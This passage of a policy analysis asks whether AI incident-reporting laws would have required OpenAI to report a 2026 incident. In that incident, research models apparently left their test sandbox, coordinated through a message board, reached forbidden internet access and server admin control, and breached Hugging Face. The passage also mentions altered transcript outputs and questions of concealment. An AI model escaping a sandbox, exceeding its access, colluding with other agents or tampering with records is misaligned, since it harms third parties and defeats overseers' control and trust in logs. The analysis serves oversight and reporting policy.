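3. **The incident showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest to prove, because an attack that injured nobody is a long way from one that kills 50 people. OpenAI has since called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that a loss of control is possible. That helps the case for reporting, but doesn't show how likely mass harm had become.

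All three elements must apply together. The evidence from August strengthens the case for the first and, to a lesser extent, the third, but a developer could still reasonably conclude that it had no duty to report. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15 days to report would have ended on 4 August. The strongest public evidence that the law applied came from the METR and Redwood team's investigation, which finished at OpenAI on 16 August.

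OpenAI's August report describes its contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and outside experts, but does not mention notifying a government body.

The FRONTIER Act would cover the breach more clearly because its definition includes loss of control over a model, even if nobody is hurt. Its 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July if the period had started on 20 July. But the bill doesn't make clear whether escaping a sandbox counts as loss of control. If it does, the late-May internet access might also have required a report, more than six weeks before the attack.

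The U.S. House of Representatives text of Rep. Moran's bill fits best, assuming the Secretary of Commerce had designated the models as covered. It lists attempts to circumvent safeguards and to obtain unauthorised access to systems. It exempts behaviour that only an evaluation elicits, if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit that behaviour, the model is not in production and the behaviour doesn't indicate what the model would do in deployment. OpenAI could cite a follow-up experiment in which the instructions and software from its public products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But the exemption requires all of these conditions, and ExploitGym was not designed to elicit attacks on Hugging Face.

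The exception would be even weaker for the early warnings, because several of the May events happened during training runs and not in evaluations.

| What OpenAI staff noticed | Seven days later |
|---|---|
| Message board and forbidden internet access, about 26 May | 2 June |
| Suspicious activity traced to ExploitGym, 27 June | 4 July |
| Administrator control of an internal server, 5 July | 12 July, during the attack |
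| Connection to Hugging Face, 20 July | 27 July |

A report due on 2 June or 4 July would have reached the Secretary before the breach. It might not have prevented anything, since an official could have put it in a queue. The duty to report depends on what "the developer" knows or reasonably believes. OpenAI says that one team saw the May activity but that leaders did not understand its significance in July. The bill doesn't specify when one team's knowledge counts as the company's, so a company in that position could dispute the first deadline.

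### The short report and the full one

Suppose OpenAI had decided that California's law applied. It could have met the four requirements with something like this:

> "Date: 11 to 13 July 2026. Reason: our models used deceptive techniques to get round our controls. Statement: during an internal test, our models left their test environment and entered another company's systems. Internal use: yes."

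California would have learned from this who was responsible, which Hugging Face didn't know on 16 July. It also gives a clear answer on internal use, and an official could guess that the models involved might not be public. But it properly covers only two of the table's seven rows, the dates and the actor. It doesn't name Hugging Face or mention the flaws, safeguards, harm, cause or response.

The public knew more than that on 21 July because OpenAI had chosen to name the models and the victim, so the state report would have added nothing for anyone who read the news. If a developer preferred to stay silent, though, the short statement might be all that anyone outside the company received.

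Because California makes amendments optional, OpenAI could have permanently left the missed warnings out of its report. The 15-day deadline would have passed one day before OpenAI first publicly described the message board, at the Black Hat security conference.

Requiring the full table by that date would have been unreasonable because OpenAI was still investigating. A short notice on 20 or 21 July, followed by a corrected report a few weeks later, would have been much better.

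### The questions outsiders asked

In July, Stephen Casper listed questions he still wanted answered, as did Arnold and Llerena. The August reports answered many of them. The last column shows whether any of the reporting lists discussed earlier, including those from outside AI, has a field for the question.

| Question | Answered in August? | Existing field |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was the sandbox to escape? (Casper) | Partly. OpenAI described the design, but nobody independent assessed it. | None for difficulty |
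| What prompts and incentives did the agents have? (Casper) | Largely. The METR team's questions included the prompts, and OpenAI described what its training had rewarded. | EU Code for inputs, none for incentives |
| How did the safeguards differ from those on public models? (Casper) | Yes. Classifiers, the usual instructions and automatic review of risky actions were missing. | Draft CIRCIA rules, for defences in place |
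| How hard was it to stop? (Casper) | Partly. Staff began stopping tests about five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July. | None |
| How did OpenAI detect the breach, and when? | Yes, through an alert eight days after the first entry. | Nuclear reports for the method, Moran's bill for the date |
| Had there been similar incidents before? | Yes, within the same research environment. | Nuclear reports, and the EU Code for near-miss data |
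| How quickly did it tell those affected? | Partly. It told Hugging Face on 20 July, but gave no dates for individual users at other services. | None of the AI lists |
| When and how would testing restart? | Partly. It gave conditions but no full timetable. | None |
| Was any harm continuing? | Partly. It described the clean-up, but not what became of all the copied data. | EU Code, through the end date |
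| What remained uncertain? | Partly. The METR team listed the gaps in its own evidence. | EU Code, for missing items |

The most revealing answer was about earlier incidents, and it was the main point of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even an honest answer to this question can be limited by its scope. By 26 August OpenAI had known about the Medicare intrusion in Australia for 15 days, but its report does not mention the intrusion, and the METR team had agreed not to examine whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a broader pattern. A form should therefore cover similar incidents across the whole company, including any still under investigation.

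Other important facts came from questions that neither Casper nor Arnold and Llerena had listed. The METR team agreed seven questions with OpenAI, including whether the agents had worked together and whether they had taken steps to conceal their actions. None of the standard lists has a field for either, although the number of agents and the message board are central to the explanation. At OpenAI's request, the team also examined whether the benchmark had contributed.

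An official should also ask whether the records of any incident involving an AI agent can be trusted. OpenAI reported that no tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The METR team found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had given it. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use other logs, but neither report makes clear whether they do. This matters because the developer's entries for dates, cause and harm all depend on its logs.

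OpenAI also controlled the terms of the outside investigation. It set the period in scope and could redact non-public information, although the investigators wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced their editing. A reader commenting on an online copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

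The investigators did not examine how the behaviour had developed during training. OpenAI itself reported that unauthorised probing of its systems had increased during one of the training runs behind the research model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, an investigator would need to search the training data for similar incidents to check such a claim. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and training again to see whether the behaviour changes. An incident report form could not supply the results of that experiment, because someone would have to run it after reading the first report.
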